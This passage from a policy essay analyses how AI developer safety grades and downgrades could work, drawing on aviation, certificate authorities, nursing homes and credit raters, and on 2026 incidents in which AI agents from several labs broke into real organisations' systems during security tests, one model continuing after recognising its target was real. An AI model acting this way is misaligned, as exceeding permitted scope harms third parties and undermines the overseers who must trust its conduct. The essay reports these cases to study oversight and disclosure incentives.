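Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) estimates that Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from about 32% before the downgrade to 27% in the first half of 2023. The freeze could account for the whole drop. If Mexican airlines kept carrying 32 passengers while their competitors added enough flights to raise the total from 100 to about 118, the Mexican share would fall to 27% even if no passengers avoided Mexican airlines out of fear. The head of Mexico's air transport chamber told Skift that the downgrade had cost the country's airlines more than a billion dollars, though she had an interest in making the loss sound large.

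In both countries, the lost flights and partnerships did more to prompt repairs than public opinion did. But the airlines' losses weren't the only reason for the repairs. India promised to recruit staff when a downgrade was still only a threat. In Mexico, the FAA sent experts several times over two years to help fix the faults (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). Even a country that badly wants its grade back may not know how to write the rules or train the inspectors.

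The repairs don't always last. Mexico had already lost Category 1 around 2010 and took about four months to regain it, according to NBAA (2021), a US business-aviation association. The FAA sees broad evidence that the programme works in the fact that two-thirds of the countries it first assessed had deficient oversight, while 90% of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. But the two figures cover different groups of countries, and the FAA removes inactive countries from the list. The figures also measure compliance with standards, not crashes.

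In a Federal Register policy statement (2022), the FAA added steps before a downgrade. It can first raise its concerns with a country informally. If the country doesn't resolve them, the FAA notifies it of a formal reassessment and immediately freezes its airlines' US services and code-shares at current levels, so the airlines can't expand them while the country drags out the review. If the country falls to Category 2, the FAA gives it a plan of corrections and sets a timetable with it. The FAA can still skip the informal stage and change a rating at once if the evidence justifies it.

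### When browsers stop trusting a certificate authority

A certificate authority checks that whoever requests a digital certificate for a website controls that site, then issues the certificate, which lets browsers confirm they have reached the real site. Browser makers keep lists of authorities they trust, and their browsers warn visitors if a site's certificate comes from anyone else.

When a browser maker removes a certificate authority from its list of trusted authorities, website owners have to buy their certificates elsewhere or lose visitors. This works even if the public never hears of the authority or its failures. Browser makers have removed several authorities, including three well-known firms.

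In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued 531 false certificates, which could be used to pose as real websites. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that the certificates covered 344 domain names and that about 300,000 Gmail accounts, mostly in Iran, appeared to have been compromised. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, but the public learned of it only in August, according to ITPro's *DigiNotar goes bankrupt after hack*. Browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, and DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy in September, though its parent company had claimed that the breach would have little effect on the business.

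Google's Chrome team found that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and that many certificates broke industry standards, CIO Dive reported. Google (2017) set out a timetable for rejecting them in stages. Owners could still get certificates from Symantec's old systems until 1 December 2017, but had to replace them before the release of Chrome 70 in late 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which says it replaced more than five million certificates, according to its press release in Vigilance Security Magazine, *DigiCert Works with Its Customers and Partners to Successfully Move Past Google's Distrust of Symantec TLS Certificates*.

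In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google described six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress after publicly reported incidents, rather than a single disaster. Chrome went on accepting certificates that Entrust had issued up to 11 November, so website owners could wait for theirs to expire before switching. The following January, Entrust (2025) announced that it was selling its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo. It presented the sale as a chance to focus on other products and did not mention Google's decision. Entrust says the transfer was complete by September 2025.

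Information played a part in each case. Some of DigiNotar's customers would surely have left on their own after news of the break-in. But Entrust stayed in business for years while its public record of failures grew, then left the market within months of Google's decision. The consequence attached to that decision explains Entrust's exit better than the information does.

None of the three firms fixed its fault and regained the browsers' trust. DigiNotar closed, and the other two sold their certificate businesses. The web may still have become safer because the firms' customers moved to other authorities, but the penalty failed to make the firms themselves improve. The penalty was tolerable partly because certificates from different authorities are largely interchangeable, which is less true of AI models.

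### The cost of a consequence that is too severe

DigiNotar's customers included Dutch government agencies, and the withdrawal of trust disrupted their online services. The Dutch state installed its own operational director at the company on 3 September 2011, according to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach. Withdrawing trust from any certificate authority has major repercussions, according to a security researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *Doomed certificate authority files for bankruptcy*, and these may fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

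Böck noted in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert* (2017) that Symantec had far more customers, and that Google's final plan for the company was significantly milder than the one Google first announced. Firms with the most customers are therefore the hardest to punish severely. A leading AI developer could expect similar restraint if hospitals, banks and government offices depended on its models.

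A developer's incentive to take precautions depends on the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that anyone will impose it. In the earlier example, skipping a round of safety tests saved a developer $20 million and raised the chance of a visible incident by 0.04. Now suppose that its customers would not react to a downgrade unless a consequence were attached to it.

| Attached consequence | Loss if imposed | Chance that it follows an incident | Expected loss per incident | Expected loss from skipping tests |
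|---|---|---|---|---|
| All business customers must leave | $5 billion | 5% | $250 million | $10 million |
| Customers may not expand their use until a retest | $1 billion | 80% | $800 million | $32 million |

The chances are invented, but they show how the milder consequence can deter more. The developer skips the tests under the harsher consequence because it expects to get away with it, but runs them under the milder one.

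The FAA's freeze on new flights is a useful model because it lets the FAA downgrade a country without stranding passengers who already have tickets, while the airlines' loss grows for as long as the fault remains. Google's treatment of Entrust also protected existing customers, but it made Entrust's business worthless once the old certificates expired.

### What could be attached to an AI grade?

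The Future of Life Institute can't require anyone to act on its AI Safety Index. Any consequence of a downgrade would have to come from a law, a buyer or an insurer. Legislators have mostly been writing rules about audits and compliance, which don't produce a grade that could later be lowered.

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest sanctions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model, ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market, and fine a provider that refuses. The Act does not create a safety grade for these models. The Commission publishes a list of models that pose "systemic risk", but models are listed mainly because they are very capable or widely used, so a listing doesn't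 show how careful the developer is. A private rater's downgrade could draw the Commission's attention to a problem, but the Commission would need its own evidence of a breach before fining anyone.

**California's SB 813** came closest to creating a grade with a legal consequence. As State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models and could withdraw a certificate from a model that no longer met their requirements. Developers of certified models would have a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. A developer that lost its certificate would lose that defence for later harm, which might cost it a lot of money without disrupting its customers. But a model either has a certificate or lacks one, so certification can't record a small decline. The protection from lawsuits could also leave victims worse off while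 it lasts.

California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report an auditor's misconduct, but it wouldn't grade the developers they audit. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of the developers. Such audits could give a rater evidence that it can't get from existing public documents, provided that the findings become public. A rater could then promise to lower a developer's grade if an auditor found that the developer had broken its own safety policy.

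In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to police themselves. If one of them broke that promise, the pressure on it would come from people who chose to react, as it would after a downgrade.

Governments could attach consequences to downgrades through their procurement contracts, without a new rating law. A contract clause might bar departments from putting a model to new uses until it passed a retest, if a named rater had lowered its grade after an incident. Existing uses would continue, as existing flights do under Category 2. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much influence a government has as a buyer, but also that it can use this influence to punish caution. Tying the clause to an independent rater's published criteria would make such abuse harder.

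**Insurance and private contracts.** An insurance policy could raise the developer's premium after a downgrade, or exclude new uses of the model until the developer has fixed the fault. The higher premium alone would be a small cost to a large developer, but a refusal to cover new uses could delay sales. Large business customers could ask for similar clauses, such as a right to leave a long contract early after a downgrade. They have the most bargaining power before they sign.

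A contract clause tied to a developer's grade would make the exact grade matter more. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C in July 2026, which may have been chance, did little harm because nothing depended on the letter. If a contract had barred new uses below C+, OpenAI would have lost sales over 0.03 points. Contracts could avoid this by excluding scheduled grade changes and covering only downgrades for which the rater names an incident, identifies the fault and explains how the developer can regain its grade.

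## Would downgrades teach developers to hide incidents?

If a rater lowered a developer's grade for every incident that became public, some developers would probably hide incidents or stop looking for them. In August 2026 such a rule would have punished Anthropic, which had searched its own records and published what it found, but not Google, which was keeping quiet about similar breaches. A rater can reduce the problem by penalizing developers more for hiding incidents than for admitting them, but only if outsiders have a fair chance of discovering what a developer hides.

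Contracts tied to the grade make hiding more tempting, because they raise the price of an honest report.

### When it pays to admit an incident

Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a developer *A* in lost business. If it stays silent, outsiders discover the incident with probability *p*, and the developer then loses *F*. A company that cares only about money will admit the incident if

$$A \leq p \times F$$

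*F* is usually larger than *A* because customers who discover a hidden incident also learn that the developer hid it. If *A* is $200 million and *F* is $500 million, the developer will come forward when the chance of discovery is at least 40%. At 30%, the expected cost of silence is only $150 million, so the developer keeps quiet.

If a rater then starts issuing downgrades that cost the developer another $100 million whether it admits the incident or is caught, admission costs $300 million and exposure costs $600 million. The chance of discovery now has to reach 50% for admission to make financial sense. A developer that estimated the chance at 45% would have admitted the incident before the downgrades began but would hide it afterwards.

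The chance of discovery depends heavily on how many people know about the incident. If two outside parties know and each independently has a one-in-five chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 36%. With five parties, it is 67%.

A developer can also avoid choosing between reporting and hiding incidents by not looking for them. If it never reads its test logs, it has nothing to admit, and a rater would struggle to accuse it of concealment. This may be a more likely response to a harsh rule than hiding incidents, because nobody has to lie.

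### Nursing homes that left out falls

US nursing homes report the data on falls used in their own star ratings. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls*, checked those data against hospital bills from 2011 to 2015. They looked for residents who went to hospital with a serious injury from a fall, such as a broken bone, and then returned to the same home, so the home should have known about the fall. They found 150,828 such falls, of which the homes had reported 57.5%.

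The homes were much better at reporting falls that were not their responsibility. They reported 94.3% of the serious falls that new residents had suffered in the month before moving in, even though staff had to learn of these from relatives or medical records.

The ratings probably explain only part of this gap. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* explains that falls among short-stay residents don't count toward the published measure. Leaving them out therefore didn't raise a home's star rating, yet homes reported only 47.2% of those falls, compared with 62.9% for long-stay residents. Carelessness or fear of lawsuits would explain that better than the ratings do. Sanghavi and colleagues also suggest that homes may handle paperwork better for arrivals than for departures.

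Whatever the motive, the omissions make the published figures misleading. A home that reports 8 of its 20 serious falls looks safer than a home of the same size that reports 9 of its 10. Nationally, the correlation between the published fall rates and the rates from hospital bills was only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even complete reporting wouldn't have produced a 1, because the two rates cover somewhat different residents and a single home has few serious falls. In the fifth of homes with the most falls, at least three-quarters still had four or five stars for quality.

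HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general, found almost the same share of unreported falls a decade later. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported their falls. This is partly because leaving out falls lowers the published rate, but it still means that families who chose a home for its low rate often chose one that under-reported.

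### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

A rated firm can also improve its record honestly, by refusing the work most likely to go wrong. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states soon published rates for individual surgeons too. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses.

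In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues used the records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to study the effects of report cards. They compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can turn down, with heart attack patients, whom hospitals have to take as emergencies. They measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. In the two states with report cards, bypass patients became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not.

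Sicker patients did worse as a result. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was less clear. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients reached teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues judged that this did not make up for the harm, at least in the short run. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

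Other researchers had found that New York's report cards greatly improved care. But they counted only patients who had the operation, so they missed anyone a surgeon had refused.

A developer could avoid incidents by running fewer dangerous tests, much as a doctor could improve their record by turning away very sick patients. The breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened while the companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems. A developer that ran fewer of these tests would know less about what its models can do. A rater that counts incidents without accounting for how much testing the developer did would reward that choice.

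### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

The FAA responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns, and the FAA agrees not to use a report against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate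 violations.

The scheme brings *A* in the disclosure condition close to zero. It also gives a pilot something in return for the report, because the waiver is useful if the FAA finds out anyway.

But the reports don't name the airline, so passengers can't use them to choose one, and a rater couldn't base a downgrade on them. Some pilots who broke a rule also escape punishment. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more near misses or more willingness to admit them. Aviation can keep near misses confidential partly because investigators publish their findings on accidents and name the airline.

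Hiding the reporter's name would also be harder in AI. Thousands of pilots might have sent any one report to NASA, but only a handful of developers could have sent a report about agents breaking into another company's servers. Pilots or controllers usually report to NASA themselves, whereas in AI the developer would have to report, unless its employees could do so without its permission.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

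ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists breaches by AI models that became public within about ten weeks. The delays below run from the breach itself.

| Developer and victim | Breach | Who made it public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing the culprit; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days |
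| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic on 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Meta: one company | – | Meta, by 6 August | – |
| Google: three companies | May | Google on 18 September, after a newspaper asked | About 4 months |
| OpenAI: Australian government portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister in September | About 3 months |

OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had already published an account of it and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so investigators might have traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and it told the public the next day. The delay sounds like reluctance in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days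 to tell Hugging Face*, but on those dates it is better evidence of poor monitoring than of concealment.

OpenAI had more freedom over the details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described its president, Greg Brockman, avoiding journalists' questions that week while the company promised a technical report. The report came out on 26 August, with an analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Australian breach, on 18 June, fell outside that window, whether or not OpenAI knew of it by then.

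Anthropic had the most freedom to stay silent. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It told the victims on 27 July and the public three days later. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Once Anthropic had told them and Irregular, the security firm that helped run the tests, it could no longer be sure the incidents would stay secret. Its decision to search 141,006 test runs in the first place is therefore more telling than its decision to go public.

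Meta disclosed its breach about a week after Anthropic's announcement. Irregular had run the tests in both cases, and its spokesperson said the issue Anthropic had already disclosed had caused Meta's breach. Meta could have stayed silent, but Anthropic's announcement had given reporters an obvious reason to look into Irregular.

Google did not publicly confirm the breaches until The Wall Street Journal asked about them, about seven weeks after Irregular told Google about them at the end of July. It had informed the three companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reported Google's argument that the breaches did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm and the model had stopped each time it identified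 the systems as real.

Google has a point about severity, since one of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising that its target was real. But customers couldn't judge severity while Google withheld the facts. A rule that downgrades every breach equally would give a company with a mild incident even more reason to keep quiet.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for statistics on health spending. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. By then OpenAI had no real choice about whether the breach became public, because the government could announce it itself. A rater would need to know when OpenAI discovered the breach, as well as when it happened,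 to judge whether the company had been slow to reveal it.

### Which developers would a simple rule have punished?

Suppose a rater had lowered each developer's grade one step as soon as its first breach became public. OpenAI would have lost a step on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and Meta in early August. Google's model had broken into as many companies as Anthropic's, but Google would have kept its grade for another six weeks, so a customer comparing the four that August would have concluded that Google's testing was the safest.

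If the rater had instead counted victims, Anthropic would have ranked worst in August, with three affected organisations compared with OpenAI's one. Anthropic knew about its three because it had looked for them.

No rater had such a rule, so none of these companies risked an automatic downgrade by speaking up, yet Google still kept quiet. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have reviewed so many old tests, or published the results so quickly, if it had known its grade would fall as a result.

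Silence does carry a risk for a developer once rivals start disclosing incidents. Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had become one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse. Customers may suspect a company that stands out in this way, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a breach, has had none, or hasn't checked. DeepSeek's and Mistral's absence from the Associated Press timeline is not by itself a reason to think their testing is safer.

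### Credit for admission and penalties for concealment

A rater can waive the downgrade for a developer that promptly discloses an incident, impose a heavier one on a developer that hides it, or do both. In the earlier example, a lower grade cost $100 million. If the rater tripled that cost for concealment, the chance of discovery needed for a developer to disclose would change as follows.

| Rater's rule | Loss from admission | Loss from exposure | Chance of discovery needed |
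|---|---|---|---|
| No downgrades | $200 million | $500 million | 40% |
| Same downgrade either way | $300 million | $600 million | 50% |
| No downgrade after prompt admission | $200 million | $600 million | 33% |
| Triple downgrade for concealment | $300 million | $800 million | 38% |
| No downgrade after prompt admission, triple for concealment | $200 million | $800 million | 25% |

The obvious objection to a waiver is that it makes incidents cheaper, so developers will do less to prevent them. That depends on whether they would have hidden the incident. A developer chooses whichever of admission and silence costs less, so an incident costs it

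$$\min(A,\; p \times F)$$

If the downgrade is the same whether the developer admits an incident or is caught hiding it, and the chance of discovery is 30%, the developer hides the incident and expects to lose $180 million. If the rater could reduce the cost of admitting it to $180 million, the developer would have no reason to hide the incident and would have as much incentive as before to prevent the next one. But $200 million of that cost comes from customers, and the rater can't waive it. At a 30% chance of discovery, the rater therefore also needs the heavier penalty for concealment.

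When outsiders already know about an incident, waiving the downgrade only weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI came forward, so a waiver could have rewarded OpenAI only for admitting that it was responsible. Anthropic had a much stronger claim to credit because it disclosed breaches that the victims had missed. A waiver should also depend on how complete the disclosure is. Otherwise, a developer could earn one by admitting only the part of an incident that others were about to find.

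Heavier penalties for concealment have limits. A rater has to show that the developer knew about the incident. This would have been easy with Google, because the date Irregular notified the company is public, but harder with the Australian portal. A harsh penalty for exposure also achieves little if admission would be just as ruinous. If browsers would have dropped DigiNotar, the Dutch certificate authority, whether it admitted its break-in or was exposed, it had nothing to lose by keeping quiet.

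### Mandatory reports and outside detection

A law could require developers to report incidents, but a legal duty doesn't produce honest records unless somebody checks them. US nursing homes had to report serious falls and still left out 43% of them, according to HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*. The inspector general could detect the omissions because hospitals bill separately for the injuries. The report says the agency that runs the ratings still hasn't carried out the inspector general's recommendation for more complete data.

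Testing firms also have records of some AI incidents. Irregular knew about Google's breaches before Google did, so requiring testing firms to report incidents would have made those breaches harder to hide. But a developer might then prefer to run its riskiest tests in-house, where no outside firm sees the logs.

Requiring developers to report incidents to the government would not necessarily inform the public or a rater. Google told federal authorities about its breaches and still kept them out of the news. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. But it defines these mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify.

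If the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, a company with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI found out about its agents' attack a week after it had ended. The company has since said that a new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). If the system works, OpenAI will have less excuse for a late report, but outsiders will be no more likely to find an incident that the company decides to hide.

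Outside detection changes *p* directly, and it worked several times in 2026. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and a newspaper prompted Google's admission. In September the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had interacted with other government websites in unexpected ways.

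But skilled victims are the most likely to detect an attack, and a company that builds AI tools is better placed than most to recognise one by an AI agent. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed that a model had been inside its systems. Outsiders are also unlikely to notice an incident that stays within the developer's network, such as an agent that evades monitoring but attacks nobody else.

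### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for researchers and auditors who examine AI systems in good faith, provided that the auditors follow established best practices. It would mainly make discovery more likely, because people who look for faults would have less reason to fear a lawsuit from the developer.

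They also want auditors to see confidential records and carry out new reviews after serious incidents. An auditor with access to test logs could find breaches that neither the victim nor the press had noticed. But Brundage and colleagues think that only their highest level of audit could rule out serious deception by the developer, and that such audits aren't yet feasible.

A safe harbour for the developers themselves would be closer to aviation's bargain. The law could, for example, waive fines for a company that reports an incident within a few days and repairs the fault. Victims would need to keep their right to compensation, or a developer could avoid paying for the damage by reporting it quickly. Even then, California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows why a company's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible. A rater can promise not to lower a developer's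 grade over a disclosure, but it can't stop a state attorney general from acting on that disclosure.

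## Who should issue a downgrade, and by what rule?

A downgrade should come from a rater that takes no money from the developers it grades, does no other business with them, and follows a rule it published before the incident. No current rater of AI developers meets these conditions and can also see the internal records needed to determine what went wrong. It would be better for auditors to establish the facts inside the company and for an independent rater to decide the grade.

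### When the rated firm pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. A bank could ask several agencies for ratings and publish only the ones it liked. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA, its top grade, in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011).

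*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models the market for credit ratings. A later version identifies three problems: agencies understate risk to win business, issuers buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value.

A simplified version shows when an agency is tempted to lie. Suppose that it earns a fee *f* only if it gives a good grade. If the grade is false, outsiders find out with probability *p* and the agency loses future business worth *R*. An agency that cares only about money will inflate the grade if

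$$f > p \times R$$

If the agency would earn a $1 million fee for a false grade and lose $50 million of business if exposed, it is honest when the chance of exposure is 5% and dishonest when it is 1%. Exposure is less likely in a boom because few borrowers default. Investors may also be more trusting then, and Bolton and colleagues found that agencies inflate grades more when more investors trust them blindly. An AI auditor would face the same temptation as long as serious accidents remained rare.

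Letting firms choose among raters distorts grades even if every rater is honest. Suppose each rater mistakes a bad product for a good one 10% of the time, independently of the others. A firm that can consult two raters and publish only the best result gets a good grade for a bad product 19% of the time, and with five raters, 41% of the time. The 2012 *Journal of Finance* version of *The Credit Ratings Game* concludes that competition between agencies can reduce efficiency for this reason. The 2009 version proposed that issuers pay before they see the rating, and that the law require publication of every rating an agency produces.

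Both remedies would suit AI audits, but they would not stop a developer from narrowing the scope of a review, as OpenAI did when it asked outside researchers to look at only one week of its agents' behaviour.

### When raters disagree

Raters with no financial incentive to be lenient can still disagree widely. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG scores that six agencies gave companies. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

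If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that about a third of the companies in one agency's bottom half are in another's top half. A company that loses a grade therefore has a fair chance of finding another agency that still rates it highly, and can quote that rating to customers. Customers who know how often agencies disagree will also give less weight to any single downgrade.

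Berg and colleagues traced 56% of the disagreement to agencies using different indicators for the same topic, 38% to their covering different topics, and only 6% to their weighting topics differently. AI raters could reduce disagreement over measurement by agreeing on what counts as an incident and how to record it, without agreeing on how much incidents matter.

Some of the differences in measurement came from what Berg and colleagues call a rater effect, in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it well on particular topics too. An agency rating AI developers could make the same mistake after a shocking incident by marking the developer down on unrelated topics. Having different people judge the incident and grade everything else would help.

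Rating agencies can agree with each other and still be wrong. The main credit agencies agreed far more than ESG agencies do, but they all misjudged mortgage securities.

### Who could rate AI developers?

| Possible rater | Access to evidence | Funding | Expertise | Who could put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | Public documents, surveys, products on sale | Donors | Can recruit outside reviewers | Donors and political allies |
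| University | The same, plus any research access that developers grant | Grants, some from industry | Strong on testing methods | Developers that supply money, computing power or jobs |
| Paid auditor | Confidential records and staff interviews | Usually the developer | Strong, but there are few auditors | The client, who can hire another auditor |
| Insurer | Documents it demands before offering cover | Premiums | Strong on past losses, weak on rare disasters | Clients, who can take their business elsewhere |
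| Government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxes | Must compete with developers for staff | Ministers, lobbyists and its own purchasing departments |

Campaign groups can act fastest because they need nobody's permission to publish, but a developer can dismiss them as biased. The Future of Life Institute, for example, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It responds to the charge of bias by saying that an outside panel decides its grades, so a rule for choosing and replacing the panel's members matters as much as the grading criteria.

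Universities have a smaller political stake, but they are slow, and a developer can end a research partnership after an unwelcome finding. Commercial testers have a similar problem. Gray Swan, which runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, sells security services to the kind of company it grades.

Auditors could see the most, but Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger of letting the developer choose and pay them. The researchers would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including rules on access, on payment that depends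 on the result, and on when an evaluator should withdraw.

A compulsory levy could fund the rater instead. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies, gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on those companies, so none of them can stop paying over a bad report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body to supervise AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

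Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a stronger incentive than auditors to be accurate. But they have less reason to publish their ratings, since doing so would help their competitors. Car insurers addressed this problem by jointly funding IIHS, which publishes crash-test ratings. Insurers could do the same for AI once enough of them cover its risks, although their ratings would probably neglect harms that no policy covers.

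Governments can compel a developer to hand over evidence, which private raters cannot do. But governments also buy from developers, can be their political allies or enemies, and take part in disputes over AI policy.

### The Pentagon's label for Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

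Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and issued the formal determination four days later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Seventeen former officials told the court that this was "conclusion first and justification later".

The government made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that on 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one version of the designation as "unlawful retaliation". According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to use the dispute to punish Anthropic more widely.

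On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other version by two votes to one. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt or spy on its use. The majority found ample support for the designation. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform.

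Anthropic had argued that the law requires malice, which Hegseth had not alleged. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was running. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not ruled on it by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the judges would agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit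 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The majority has a point about the Pentagon's needs, since an army has good reason to worry if software it relies on may not carry out an order. But this is a buyer's judgement that a product doesn't suit its purposes, and "supply chain risk" suggests something much worse to everyone else. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said on CNBC in November that the reason was Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid uses the department needs. A hospital choosing an AI model might count the same restrictions in Anthropic's favour.

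The label also has no levels of severity, and the obvious way for Anthropic to get it lifted is to remove a safeguard. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, so even a win in court may not undo the damage.

Companies may see more such labels. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) treats new federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that the government is relying more on its supply chain powers. A government rater would be more credible if it were outside the departments that buy AI, published its criteria in advance and gave its reasons before its verdict.

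### The parts of a downgrade rule

A rule should first define which events make the rater open a case. For example, the rater could open one whenever an AI system harms somebody or acts outside its permissions, provided the developer admits it or two independent records confirm it. A lawsuit or bad press alone would not be enough. The rater should not wait for a court ruling either, since that can take years.

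The rater could publish an "under review" notice within five working days of opening a case, much as Standard & Poor's does when it may change a credit rating. The notice would state the known facts and leave the grade unchanged. Customers might still react to it, so a rater that could not justify a downgrade could punish a developer by keeping the case open. The notice should therefore lapse after 60 days unless the rater explains why it needs longer.

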